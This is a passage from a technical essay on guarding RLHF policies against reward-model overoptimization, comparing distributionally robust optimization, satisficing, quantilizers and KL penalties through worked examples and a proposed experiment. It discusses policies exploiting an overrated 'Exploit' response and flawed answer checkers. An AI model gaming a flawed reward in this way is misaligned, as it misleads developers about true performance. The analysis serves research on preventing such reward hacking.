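In one test, ten stores ordered stock before they knew demand and paid for emergency orders afterwards. Demand rose by a fixed amount that the methods had to guess. When the guess was too low, both robust methods, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and satisficing, generally cost less than ordinary planning, and satisficing cost less than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, satisficing gradually became more expensive than ordinary planning. DRO did worst where early orders were cheap. It ordered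 so much stock that emergency costs fell almost to zero, and any further caution only added the cost of stock that nobody needed.

The same waste can occur in policy optimization. In the four-response example, the quantilizer with $q=0.1$ gives Exploit once in 1,000 responses and earns a true reward of 0.996. Raising $q$ to 0.2 halves the frequency of Exploit, which avoids a loss of 0.0015, but it also halves the share of Good, and the true reward falls to 0.50. Setting $q$ too low does less harm at first, since $q=0.01$ still earns 0.96. But at $q=0.0001$ the policy gives only Exploit and earns −3.

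All the shifts in Li and colleagues' tests come from outside. Satisficing could still be useful in RLHF, because a developer rarely knows before training how far the policy will move. If KL divergence replaces the Wasserstein distance, the identity for KL balls turns the condition into

$$k\log\mathbb E_Q\big[e^{\ell/k}\big]\;\le\;\tau.$$

Let the loss be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, and let $Q$ be the reference policy in the four-response example. Setting τ = 0.1 gives $k=0.84$, so every policy's average overestimate is at most 0.1 plus 0.84 per nat of divergence from $Q$. At β = 1/3, this bound is 2.0 points and the actual overestimate is 1.3. As with the earlier bounds, a sample with no Exploit would remove the protection, because $k$ would then be 0.

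### When the loss of capability is worth it

Let $p$ be the probability that Exploit's high score is an error. If the score is correct, choosing the quantilizer at $q=0.1$ over the tilt at β = 0.25 costs 1.40 points. If Exploit is worth −3, the choice saves 2.92 points. On average the protection pays when

$$2.92\,p>1.40\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 32%. If Exploit were worth −30, the threshold would be about 6%. Strong protection is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake would be very harmful, even if mistakes are rare.

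Pessimism is likely to reduce capability without any benefit in three situations. The proxy may already rank responses correctly, as it nearly did in Wang and colleagues' run with 95.2% agreement. The protection may already have removed the harm, as in the stores with too much stock. Or the worst case may be something that will not happen, such as half of all annotators reversing their preferences.

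When a program can check a task's answers, a KL penalty may mostly slow the model's improvement, unless the checker has flaws that the policy can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite recent large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one with rule-based rewards. A penalty is more likely to be worthwhile for open-ended writing judged by a small reward model, because the reward model's ranking of new responses is much less certain.

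### Measuring the price directly

A test could separate the capability lost to protection from the benefit by running every method twice. In the first run, the policy would train on the true reward, for example on problems whose answers a program can check. That reward has no flaws to protect against, so any shortfall relative to unprotected training is the capability lost. In the second run, the policy would train on a flawed proxy for the same problems, and any gain in true reward over unprotected training would be the benefit.

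Each method would also need runs at half and at twice its best radius, since developers will often misjudge it. Researchers would tune every method with the same number of trials, using a reward model that is not used in the final evaluation, and would choose the stopping point without looking at the true reward. Testing policies much larger than 0.5 billion parameters would show whether a stronger optimizer increases the benefit of robustness faster than the loss in capability.

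If the loss in capability stayed small at twice the best radius, developers could safely err toward a larger radius. If accuracy instead fell as steeply as it did for Mandal and colleagues' reward models between radii of 0.2 and 0.4, developers would need a good estimate of the shift before robust training was worth using.
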